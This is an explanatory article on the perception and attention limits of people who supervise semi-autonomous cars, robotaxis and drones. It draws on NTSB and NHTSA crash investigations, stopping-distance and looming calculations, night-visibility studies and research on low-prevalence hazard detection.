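# Human perception limits and operator trust in semi-autonomous vehicles that fail suddenly

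## What a human supervisor is asked to do, and in how much time

A semi-autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for much of a journey, while a human supervisor must watch it and intervene when it fails. Examples include cars with hands-free motorway driving, prototype robotaxis with an employee behind the wheel, and many drones. Failures are rare, so supervisors have nothing to do but watch most of the time, but when one happens, they often have only a few seconds to respond. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, investigate whether people can do this. They study what people can see at a distance, how attention lapses, how long a person needs to regain control, and how trust in a machine that nearly always works changes the way people watch it.

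The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes from early 2024 in which the driver of a Ford Mustang Mach-E had switched on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of an interstate at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars, killing the drivers of both. Neither the Ford drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered before impact. NTSB attributed the drivers' inaction to distraction and overreliance (depending on automation beyond what it can do, or without monitoring it). The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking.

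### Who watches the road

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from none (0) to full (5). Each level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. Supervision mainly concerns Levels 2 to 4.

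At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible. SAE International uses the word "supervise" for this job, which means monitoring the feature, correcting its mistakes and doing any driving it leaves undone. The standard allows the short glances away that any driver makes, such as to read a sign or tune a radio. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. Taking one's hands off the wheel does not change the level, and neither does failing to watch the road, because the driver still has a duty to watch it.

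At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives and watches the road within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may look away but must resume control when the vehicle signals a take-over request. The driver therefore needs to be receptive to the signal, which is less demanding than monitoring. SAE International gives the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without watching it. After the request, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds", but the standard doesn't specify how many.

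A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over within the conditions it was designed for. If something breaks or those conditions end, it brings the vehicle to a stable stop by itself.

The most important boundary for a supervisor is between Levels 2 and 3. In an earlier summary chart, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, the human driver monitors the driving environment up to Level 2, and the system monitors it from Level 3. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* puts this more plainly for the public: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

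A test-vehicle operator does not fit neatly into this scheme. The developer may intend the vehicle for Level 4, where nobody needs to watch the road, but it employs an operator because it does not yet know whether the vehicle is good enough. Until it knows, the operator has the same duties as a Level 2 driver, who must watch the road and be ready to act without a request from the vehicle. Unlike a private driver, who bought the system for convenience and uses it to get somewhere, the operator is paid, works under an employer's rules, usually has training, and makes trips partly to find failures.

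Drones fall outside a standard written for road vehicles. Its nearest category is the remote driver, who operates a vehicle without sitting at its controls, whether or not it is in sight. A remote driver cannot feel the vehicle move. When a tyre bursts (one of SAE International's examples), someone in the driver's seat notices the car pulling to one side before any message appears. A drone operator has to detect a failure on a screen or by watching the aircraft from the ground, and any delay in the video link reduces the time left to respond.

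### Three kinds of sudden failure

Automation can fail suddenly in three ways: it misses an obstacle, detects one but misjudges it, or loses a control function.

In the San Antonio crash, the Ford probably did not detect the Honda. Its automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it judges a collision imminent, was switched on but never requested braking, so NTSB inferred that it had detected no hazard ahead. However, the module that should have stored the camera and radar data recorded nothing about the crash, so it is possible that a sensor registered the Honda and the software discounted it.

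The Philadelphia record is better, and it shows that the software misjudged the threat. The car's combined radar and camera data first contained the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 15 m away, and the software's confidence that it was a threat was too low to trigger braking. One of Ford's design choices also bears on both crashes. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit to avoid false alarms, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stationary car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the limit, so a driver who had read all of it could still have expected the car to slow down.

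Losing a control function is closer to what most people mean by a breakdown. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fault prevents a steering feature from detecting the lane markings. The feature displays a message as it switches off, and the driver must steer immediately. A function can also stop working without a message. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) reproduced this in a driving simulator, where the adaptive cruise control did not respond when the car ahead began to brake.

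In a silent failure, the automation stops handling the situation correctly and gives no warning. Undetected obstacles nearly always produce silent failures, because the system cannot warn about an obstacle it has not detected. This limits the protection Level 3 automation can provide, since the driver is allowed to look elsewhere and receives no take-over request for an obstacle the system misses.

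SAE International uses "system failure" only for malfunctions. It excludes temporary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that come from a feature's inherent design limits, so a Level 2 car that drives into a stationary vehicle may not have had a system failure. The definition is useful to engineers who need to separate faults from limits, but the supervisor has to handle both.

### The distance needed to stop

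How much time the supervisor has depends on how much road the vehicle needs. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the stopping distance is

D = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the time from the moment the obstacle comes into view until the brakes bite, and a the deceleration under braking.

The term v·t is the distance the vehicle travels at its original speed, v, during the delay, t, before the driver responds. LibreTexts' *Sight Distance*, a textbook chapter on road design, calls this delay perception-reaction time and includes it because a braking formula alone assumes that the driver responds instantly.

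The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance. A vehicle that slows at a steady rate a takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is v/2, halfway between the starting speed and zero. Multiplying v/a by v/2 gives v²/(2a). Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the braking distance, but only doubles the distance covered during the delay.

The worked example below uses the San Antonio speed and the Philadelphia speed limit. The response times and the deceleration of 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road) are assumed.

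| Speed | Response time t | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s) | 1.5 s | 50 m | 80 m | 130 m |
| 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s) | 2.5 s | 83 m | 80 m | 163 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 1.5 s | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m |

At the higher speed, a car covers 130 m in a little under four seconds, and it travels another 33 m during the extra second of delay. A driver who needed 130 m to stop, had exactly 130 m, and responded one second late would hit the obstacle at about 48 mph.

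Braking too late to prevent a crash is still far better than not braking, because the lower impact speed may prevent deaths. The NTSB cites an analysis of American crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

Road designers use the same formula with more cautious assumptions. *Stopping Sight Distance*, from the Texas Department of Transportation's design guidance, sets the response time at 2.5 seconds and the deceleration at 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²), about half the value in the worked example. The resulting distances are 820 ft (250 m) for a design speed of 75 mph and 360 ft (110 m) for 45 mph. A road that meets these figures gives an alert driver room to stop without emergency braking, provided nothing hides the obstacle.

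The San Antonio driver had much more time to respond than the Philadelphia driver. In San Antonio, the straight road gave a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 ft (396 m), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Even with a 2.5-second response and the braking assumed above, the driver could have done nothing for the first seven seconds and still have stopped. For the Philadelphia crash, NTSB calculated a sight line of at least 524 ft (160 m) around the curve, about 5 seconds at 71 mph, and a car that swerved out of the way at the last moment may have blocked part of it. By the Texas figures, 524 ft is enough to stop from 55 mph, but 70 mph requires 730 ft. At the posted 45 mph, the same view would have lasted nearly 8 seconds.

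The formula leaves out steering, which can get a vehicle past an obstacle when there is no longer room to stop. In both cities, the driver ahead of the Ford steered around the obstacle. The San Antonio driver changed lanes cleanly, but the Philadelphia driver lost control and hit the barriers.

### Where the seconds go

The response time t covers several steps. The driver has to see the obstacle, which requires looking in roughly the right direction, and recognize it as a stationary car. The driver then has to decide whether to brake or steer, and move a foot to the pedal or the hands to the wheel. In a hands-free car, the hands may have further to go. The brakes also need a moment to build up force, for which the NTSB allowed 0.2 seconds in a braking calculation of its own.

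The response time t varies with the situation. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues pooled five earlier simulator studies in which drivers without automation responded to surprise braking by a car ahead. Average response times ranged from about 1.0 to 3.3 seconds, which includes the values of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds in the worked example.

Before deciding how to respond to an obstacle, the supervisor of an automated car must recognise it and then judge that this time the car will not act. The driver of an ordinary car does not need the second step, because he or she knows that nobody else will brake for a stationary vehicle ahead. The supervisor has good reason to expect the car to brake, because it has done so many times before.

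Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model. As a driver closes on a vehicle, its image grows on the retina, an effect called looming, which tells the viewer that the gap is shrinking. The model measures looming as the inverse of time to collision, the seconds left if nothing changes. It then subtracts the looming that the driver expected to see. The remainder is a prediction error, ε, and evidence for braking, A, builds up from it:

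dA/dt = k·ε − m + noise

Here k sets how strongly the error counts, and m represents all other evidence for or against braking. The driver brakes when A reaches 1. With conventional cruise control, which holds a speed and ignores traffic, the driver does not expect the car to brake, so all of the looming counts as error. With adaptive cruise control, the driver expects the car to brake, so the error is only the looming beyond what would occur if it braked properly. Because this error is smaller, the evidence takes longer to build up and the driver brakes later.

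In the simulator experiment, drivers travelled at 100 km/h, 2.5 seconds behind another car, until it braked. As predicted, they responded significantly later when adaptive cruise control failed silently than when they were using conventional cruise control. The reason for the delay is less certain. A rival model, in which the monotony of monitoring lowers the driver's arousal and so reduces k, also matched the data well. Both models at first predicted slower responses than the drivers produced, so the researchers had to refit them. The expectation model had the advantage that it could predict average responses to the silent failure with the same parameters that fitted driving with conventional cruise control.

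Whatever the mechanism, waiting to see whether the car will brake uses up time the driver needs for braking. In a second worked example, again with assumed numbers, a car at 74.7 mph normally slows for a stationary vehicle at a comfortable 3 m/s², so it must begin braking about 186 m away. A supervisor who waits until that point and feels no deceleration has 106 m, or 3.2 seconds, left before even hard braking at 7 m/s² would be too late. In that time, the supervisor must notice that nothing has happened, decide what to do and move. If the car normally brakes later and harder, at 5 m/s², the interval shrinks to just under one second, which is less than either response time in the table.

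Driving more slowly does not lengthen this interval. At 45 mph, with comfortable braking at 3 m/s², it is only 1.9 seconds, because the car starts braking much closer to the obstacle. Lower speed does help a supervisor who acts on the first clear view, and it makes a late response less deadly. The supervisor can also brake before the car normally would. That is the safe choice, but it means overriding a system that would usually have braked in time, and a driver who does it every time has in effect stopped using the feature.

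## How far ahead a person can see and recognise an obstacle

A supervisor who intends to brake at the first clear view of an obstacle must first recognise it as an obstacle. Three distances matter. The line-of-sight distance is how far away the object is when nothing solid blocks the driver's view of it any longer. The detection distance is how far away it is when the driver can first notice that something is there, which depends on the object's size, brightness and contrast. The recognition distance is how far away it is when the driver can first tell that it is standing still in the vehicle's path.

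On a straight motorway at night, the distance at which a driver can see an obstacle and the distance at which they can recognise it can differ by hundreds of metres. A driver can see the tail lamps of a stationary car from a long way off, but at that distance they look like the lamps of any other car. *Comparing a Timed Exposure Methodology to the Nighttime Recognition Responses* describes a more extreme case, in which a driver approaching a car parked sideways across the road may see only a floating light and have no idea what it is attached to. The stopping-distance formula counts the driver's delay from the moment the obstacle comes into view. If the driver recognises the obstacle later than that, they have less road to stop in than the sight distance.

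### How the image of a car grows

A distant car of width W, at distance D, fills an angle θ of about W/D radians at the driver's eye. If the car is stationary and the driver approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of

dθ/dt ≈ W·v/D²

The looming rate is how fast the angle an obstacle fills in the driver's view grows. It is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the image hardly changes for most of the approach and then grows very quickly. For a driver approaching a stationary car 1.8 m wide at 74.7 mph (33.4 m/s), the rate is 0.0004 radians per second (rad/s) at 400 m, 0.0015 at 200 m, 0.006 at 100 m and 0.024 at 50 m.

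Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives D/v, the time to collision, so a driver can in principle judge the time left from the image without knowing the distance or speed. *Rear End Collisions*, a page by the human-factors consultancy Visual Expert, cites the psychologist James Gibson's view that drivers must rely on such angles because the eye receives no direct measure of distance or speed. This would explain why people are so poor at estimating either.

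When the looming rate is very low, a person cannot see the growth at all. Setting the rate equal to the lowest value a driver can perceive, and solving for distance, gives

D = √(W·v / threshold)

With a threshold of 0.003 rad/s, the driver in the example can perceive that the gap is closing from about 142 m, or 4.2 seconds before impact. The table shows how this distance changes with the threshold. It is based on the assumptions that the brakes take effect 1.5 seconds after the driver reaches the threshold and that the car then slows at 7 m/s², so the car needs 130 m to stop.

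| Looming threshold | Distance at threshold | Time to collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 rad/s | 142 m | 4.2 s | Stops with 12 m to spare |
| 0.006 rad/s | 100 m | 3.0 s | Hits at about 46 mph |
| 0.03 rad/s | 45 m | 1.3 s | Hits at full speed, before braking |

Even at the lowest threshold, the 12 m margin is only about a third of a second of travel. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would hit the car at about 39 mph.

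The distance at which a driver can see looming grows with the square root of speed, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 45 mph, the driver can perceive the closing gap from 110 m away and needs 59 m to stop. Above about 80 mph, a driver who relies on looming alone and takes 1.5 seconds to react cannot stop in time.

### How firm the threshold is

The figure of 0.003 rad/s comes from *Scaling of relative velocity between vehicles* (Hoffmann and Mortimer, 1996). Four groups of people compared closing speeds as ratios, for instance by judging one to be twice another. They could do this only when the car's image grew faster than about 0.003 rad/s. The result depended heavily on how comfortable they were with ratios, and engineering students came closer to the true values than members of the public. The task also required people to judge how fast the gap was closing, not just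 notice that it was. Levulis (2016) gives a range of 0.003 to 0.006 rad/s, citing this work and a later study.

Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014) report in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* that reconstructions of real crashes suggest a threshold about ten times larger, but they argue that the lower value is the true limit of perception. Two of the three had produced that lower value themselves, but there is good reason to agree with them. A reconstruction can only show when a driver responded, and a driver who was looking elsewhere responds late however good their eyesight is. The lower value is therefore a better guide to what an attentive driver can perceive, though the higher one may better describe what drivers in crashes did.

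A more basic objection is that no fixed threshold exists. Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, showed 22 people a picture of the back of a car, sized as if it were 20 m or 40 m away. After a random delay, the picture began to grow as if the car were braking gently, except in one trial in six, to discourage guessing. Participants pressed a key when they saw the car coming closer. They responded at lower looming rates when the image grew more slowly, whereas with a fixed threshold they would have responded at the same looming rate every time.

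Markkula and colleagues explain this by evidence building up over time, as in the braking model of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues. Slow growth over a long time therefore counts as much as fast growth over a short time. In this experiment, an accumulation model fitted the response times better than a threshold model for all but one participant. The finding matters because courts use the fixed threshold to decide whether an attentive driver could have avoided a crash. But the participants were staring at a single picture and waiting for it to grow, so the experiment cannot show how early a driver would notice the same growth on a real road.

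The looming formula is still a useful approximation. Muttart, Kuzel and colleagues (2021), in *Factors that Influence Drivers’ Responses to Slower-Moving or Stopped Lead Vehicles*, used published data to compare several ways of predicting when drivers respond. Looming equations predicted the responses best. A single standard response time, which many simple calculations assume, failed in most crash scenarios. They also found that, whether or not a crash follows, many drivers glance at a mirror just before the looming threshold, unaware that it is a bad time to look away.

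### Why a stopped car looks like a moving one

At 300 m, the driver is nine seconds from hitting the stationary car in the example, but the car's image grows at only about 0.0007 rad/s, less than a quarter of the lowest threshold. The driver cannot see the difference between this car and one travelling at the driver's own speed, whose image doesn't grow at all.

Recognising an object as a car does not help a driver detect that it is getting closer. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, a review of research on human control, attributes recognition and the detection of approach to different pathways in the brain, which can work at different speeds. A driver waiting in a queue may know the make and colour of every car ahead and still not notice that their own handbrake is off.

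When drivers cannot see a vehicle ahead growing larger, they rely on experience. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) points out that experience leads them to expect vehicles on a highway to be moving, which makes a stopped one harder to recognise. NTSB investigators similarly thought that, in the San Antonio crash, light traffic at 9:48 p.m. would have led drivers to expect a clear road, and that looming would have been the main cue that the Honda was stationary. By the formula, that cue became visible only in about the last four of the 12 seconds that the Honda was in view.

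Other cues can help a driver recognise a stopped car earlier. Muttart and colleagues found that drivers responded much earlier than looming predicts when the vehicle was parked on the shoulder or stood sideways across the road. Both positions show that it is not part of the traffic flow. Drivers also responded much earlier when they were following closely or were in congestion, where they have reason to expect stopped vehicles. These cues are absent when a driver approaches a car stopped straight in its lane on an open road.

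A vehicle's lights give approaching drivers only limited help. Steady brake lights show that the brake pedal is pressed, but not whether the car is slowing slightly or standing still. Emergency flashing lights are more informative, and Muttart and colleagues found that drivers commonly responded 0.2 to 0.35 seconds faster to a vehicle that displayed them. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 7 to 12 m in that time, which could still decide the outcome when the whole margin is 12 m.

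Noticing that a gap is closing also differs from judging it dangerous. Weaver, DeLucia and Jupe (2021) measured the two separately in driving simulators. Drivers did both later in complex road scenes than in simple ones, but only when the closing speed was 30 mph or more. A driver approaching a stationary car on a motorway is almost always closing at least that fast.

### At night

In the dark, a driver may see only a car's tail lamps, so the W in the looming formula becomes the distance between the lamps. If they are 1.2 m apart (an assumed figure), the driver in the example can perceive that the gap is closing from 116 m instead of 142 m, and no longer has room to stop. Muttart and colleagues found significantly later responses in poor light when the lamps were closer together than normal, and when they were narrower or dimmer.

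In *Influence of Taillight Brightness on the Ability to Recognize Closing Speed*, Dinakar, Muttart and colleagues (2018) showed observers four-second video clips, filmed as if from a commercial vehicle approaching a slow one on an unlit highway. The vehicle ahead appeared at 91, 128 or 152 m, the closing speed was 25 or 65 mph, and the tail lamps were either bright or 80% dimmer, as old lamps can be. Observers were worse at telling whether the gap was closing or widening when the vehicle was farther away, its lamps were dim or the closing speed was low. They also judged brighter lamps to be nearer. The observers had nothing else to do, so the task is unlikely to be easier on the road.

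At night, an obstacle without lamps or reflectors is visible only as far as the driver's headlights reach. The *AET Headlights Fact Sheet* (2019) from AAA, the American motoring organisation, reports that low beams light a non-reflective object well enough to be seen at 300 ft (91 m) with the simplest halogen lamps, 400 ft (122 m) with halogen projector or xenon lamps, and 450 ft (137 m) with LEDs. Under the guidelines AAA used, which come from the association of state highway officials, these distances are too short on unlit roads at speeds above 39, 45 and 52 mph respectively. High beams reach about 28% further on average, but 64% of Americans who drive at night told AAA that they do not regularly use them. *Driving at Night*, part of Georgia DDS's driver manual, gives a shorter low-beam range of about 250 ft (76 m) and tells drivers to be able to stop within it.

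Drivers may not recognise an object even when it is lit. In *Making night-time pedestrians safer using innovative clothing designs*, Black, Brough and colleagues (2023) measured how far away drivers could recognise a person. Fourteen people aged 19 to 28, all with normal vision, drove laps of a closed 1 km circuit without street lighting, using low beams. Two experimenters walked on the spot at the roadside in different outfits. Drivers tapped a pad when they recognised a pedestrian, and again when they could tell which way the person was facing. On some laps one pedestrian was absent or stood somewhere else, so drivers could not rely on remembering where the pedestrians were.

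The last column of the table gives the highest speed from which a driver could stop within the recognition distance, calculated by again assuming a response time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s².

| Clothing | Recognised a pedestrian | Identified direction | Highest speed to stop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 m | 26 m | 31 mph |
| Fluorescent yellow top, black trousers | 54 m | 39 m | 42 mph |
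| Sports outfit with some reflective material | 74 m | 52 m | 52 mph |
| Reflective strips on the moving joints | 135 m | 118 m | 77 mph |

The placement of the reflective material mattered more than its amount. The outfit with the thinnest strips had slightly less reflective material visible from the front than the sports outfit (39 cm² against 45 cm²), but drivers recognised its wearer from 134 m away, compared with 83 m for the sports outfit. Strips at the wrists, elbows, knees and ankles show the motion of walking, which people readily identify as human. Fluorescent fabric helped comparatively little because it needs the ultraviolet light in daylight to glow.

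Most drivers would probably recognise pedestrians at shorter distances than these, because the participants were young, had no other traffic to distract them, and knew that they were looking for pedestrians. Even so, their results varied widely. For a person in black facing the car, the mean distance was 32 m and the standard deviation was 23 m.

Knowing what to look for matters a great deal at night. The review *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving* describes two experiments in which Graf and Krebs put objects such as a small carton, a car muffler and a model pedestrian by the road without telling the drivers. The drivers detected them later at night than by day. High beams made no significant difference in the first experiment and only a slight one in the second. Similarly, a supervisor whose vehicle has handled every previous journey has no particular reason to search the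 road for obstacles, even with more light on it.

Drivers also get little feedback about how poorly they see at night. Lane markings and road signs reflect the headlights, so steering feels almost as easy as by day, and drivers can easily assume that everything else is equally visible. On most nights, they meet no dark obstacle in the road that would show them otherwise. Drivers who pass a pedestrian in black clothing may never find out how late they noticed the person, or may not notice the person at all.

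### Curves, crests and the vehicle ahead

Good lighting doesn't help when something blocks the view. On a curve of radius R, with a wall or barrier M metres to the inside of the driver's path, the line of sight cuts across the bend and just touches the barrier. Its length is approximately

S = √(8·R·M)

On a curve with a radius of 500 m and a barrier 5 m away, the driver can see about 141 m ahead. If roadworks move the barrier 2 m closer, that distance drops to 110 m. The Philadelphia work zone had a tighter curve and narrower shoulders than the original road, and both changes reduce how far a driver can see.

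A hilltop hides anything below the driver's line of sight over the crest. If the crest has a vertical radius R, the driver's eyes are at height h₁ and the obstacle's top is at height h₂, the sight distance is about √(2·R·h₁) + √(2·R·h₂). For an assumed radius of 5,000 m and eyes 1.1 m above the road, a tail lamp at 0.6 m comes into view at 182 m, but a piece of tyre 0.15 m high does so only at 144 m. Muttart and colleagues report that rear-end crashes are significantly more common on inclines, at interchanges and in work zones. Short sight lines may be one reason, though queues also form in these places.

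The vehicle ahead can hide an obstacle even on a straight road. In a cut-out, that vehicle leaves the lane and reveals the obstacle to the driver behind. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the second driver's time to the obstacle is the gap between the vehicles in seconds plus the time the first driver had left when clearing the lane. If the first driver clears the lane one second before they would have reached the obstacle, a driver following one second behind has two seconds, and a driver following two seconds behind has three.

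NTSB notes that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, includes cut-outs at both two and three seconds in its tests of driver assistance. For a driver, the impact speed follows from

v_impact = √(v² − 2·a·v·(T − t))

where T is the time to collision at the reveal, t the response time and a the deceleration. If the expression under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. The worked example below assumes a stationary car, a response of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s².

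| Speed | Time to collision at reveal | Distance at reveal | Distance left when brakes bite | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.7 mph | 2 s | 67 m | 17 m | 66 mph |
| 74.7 mph | 3 s | 100 m | 50 m | 46 mph |
| 45 mph | 2 s | 40 m | 10 m | 36 mph |
| 45 mph | 3 s | 60 m | 30 m | Stops with about 1 m to spare |

Looming is less of a problem in these cases because the obstacle is already close. At the higher speed, its image grows at about 0.013 rad/s at the two-second reveal and 0.006 rad/s at the three-second one, so an attentive driver can perceive the closing gap almost at once but doesn't have enough road left to stop. For a given starting speed, the impact speed depends only on the difference between T and t, so a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond to the three-second reveal also hits the obstacle at 66 mph. To stop from 74.7 mph with a 1.5-second response, the driver would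 need to see the obstacle 3.9 seconds ahead. With less time than that, the driver may still be able to steer around it, as the driver in front just did, if the next lane is free.

### Crashes where the view was long enough

Many crashes involve an obstacle that had been in plain view for a long time, which suggests that poor visibility does not explain most failures of supervision. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), into crashes of Tesla cars using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In 109 crashes where the front of the car struck something in its path, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The estimate was five seconds or more in 59 crashes, including 19 with at least ten seconds. It was between two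 and five seconds in 42 crashes and under two seconds in only eight.

Under the assumptions used here, five seconds is enough to stop from 74.7 mph, even with a response time of 2.5 seconds, if the driver recognises the hazard as soon as it is visible. A driver who has to wait until looming reaches 0.003 rad/s has 4.2 seconds, which is enough with a response time of 1.5 seconds but not with 2.5. Cases between two and five seconds are harder to judge because the outcome depends on the speed, the light and the kind of obstacle. NHTSA's times measure when a hazard came into view, and the driver may have recognised it later. The sample consists entirely of crashes, so it cannot show how often Autopilot drivers saw a hazard in time and avoided it.

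Many of the obstacles in such crashes were easy to see. In an earlier analysis of sixteen Autopilot crashes at first-responder and road-maintenance scenes, NHTSA found that, where video existed, the scene would have been visible for about eight seconds on average. In the later investigation, NHTSA could establish the driver's response before impact in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

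## Why people can look at a hazard and not respond

Some of the Autopilot drivers who hit obstacles in plain view were probably looking elsewhere. But a driver can look straight at an obstacle and do nothing, because what people notice and how soon they act depend on what they expect.

Expectation influences where people look. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, drivers watched road videos and clicked where they thought a hazard would appear. Their clicks converged most between 2 and 0.5 seconds before the hazard began. The clicks also matched moderately well with where 30 other drivers had looked while watching the same videos. If drivers look where they expect a hazard, a driver who expects none has little to guide where they look.

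### Hazards that hardly ever happen

People who are looking for hazards can find them quickly. Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020) tested 49 people with videos of real traffic in *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*. According to MIT CSAIL's news release, *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard and 388 milliseconds to choose a way of avoiding it. Older drivers needed longer. These figures measure how long a person needs to see the scene, and exclude the time taken to move a hand or foot.

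Half the clips in that kind of experiment contain a hazard, but hazards are much rarer on ordinary roads. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) therefore varied the proportion in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*. Participants watched hundreds of dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long. The hazard clips ended just as the driver who filmed them began to react. Participants pressed one key if they saw something that would need a response on the road and another if they did not, then learned whether they were right.

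| Clips containing a hazard | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 4% | 40% |
| 1% | 57% |

Sixteen people completed the sessions at 50% and 4%, and 32 others completed those at 10% and 1%.

The participants' ability to tell hazards from ordinary traffic hardly changed. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates that ability (d′) from a person's reluctance to report a hazard (c):

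d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. When hazards fell from 50% of clips to 4%, d′ rose from 2.31 to 2.53, which could be chance, but c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, meaning that participants needed more evidence before they would say "hazard". False alarms fell from 8.6% of harmless clips to 1.4%.

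For someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, this is a sensible policy. If hazards make up a proportion p of cases, the theory puts the best level of reluctance at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] / d′

In a worked example with an assumed sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the ideal observer would miss 11% of hazards when half the clips contain one, 51% when 4% do and 72% when 1% do. The real participants missed fewer than that when hazards were rare. On the road, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If misses are weighted 100 times as heavily, the ideal observer facing 1% hazards misses about a tenth of them but raises nearly 12 false alarms for each hazard caught. A supervisor of an automated car who responded this way would brake repeatedly for things the car would have handled.

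Feedback made participants reluctant to respond. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling them whether each answer was right, they missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nobody tells drivers on the road whether they responded correctly, but the researchers point out that drivers give themselves feedback whenever they realise that they did not need to brake. Someone supervising a semi-autonomous car gets the same feedback each time the car slows by itself.

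Warning people about the effect did not remove it. Half of the participants in the 10% and 1% sessions read beforehand that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them, but they did no better than the rest. Careless key presses did not cause the effect either. When an experiment let people correct their answers, they still missed 34% of hazards at 4% prevalence, compared with 18% at 50%.

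The 57% figure is imprecise because each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so a single miss changed that person's rate by 20 percentage points. The participants were also sitting at a computer with nothing at stake, but the problem seems to persist when the stakes are higher. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers there than in a session where half the images contained one. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, a further analysis of the road clips, people given feedback missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. The effect in that quarter was no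 longer statistically significant when people could correct their answers.

Some evidence also comes from simulated driving. The Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* describes an experiment in which Vanessa Beanland and her colleagues asked 40 adults to report motorcycles and buses as they drove. Half met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met the reverse. Each group was slower to detect the type of vehicle it met less often.

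*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several attempts to help people find rare targets in laboratory searches, including having them work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The equivalent for a supervisor might be regular practice emergencies, which would probably also cause more needless braking.

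### Looking away, and looking without seeing

A driver who is looking elsewhere cannot respond to a hazard, even if they expect it. In a driving-simulator study of glances at a display inside the car, Horrey and Wickens (2007) found that glances of 1.6 seconds or longer made up 22% of all glances but accounted for 86% of the crashes. From these figures, a long glance was about 22 times as likely as a shorter one to be involved in a crash.

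Horrey and Wickens argued that average glance length can mislead designers. Two displays can attract glances of the same average length, but one is much more dangerous if drivers occasionally look at it for three seconds. The same applies to supervising automation. At 74.7 mph, a car covers 53 m in 1.6 seconds, and a supervisor who nearly always looks up sooner than that can still miss a failure that occurs during a rare long glance.

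A driver who looks back at the road may still not notice what is on it. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone fails to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else. *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes while they watched road videos. When a second visual task distracted them, they had never looked at about two-thirds of the hazards they missed, and had looked at the remaining third without reporting them. Distraction reduced accuracy even for hazards that people looked at directly.

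Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that observers who glanced quickly at traffic scenes could miss pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, especially when the scene was crowded, even though such road users belong there. They attribute these misses to objects competing for limited processing in the first moments of seeing. An empty motorway has few competing objects, so competition probably doesn't explain why a driver there stares at a stationary car and does nothing.

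### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which Volvo researchers put 106 drivers through three test-track experiments with automation that worked almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

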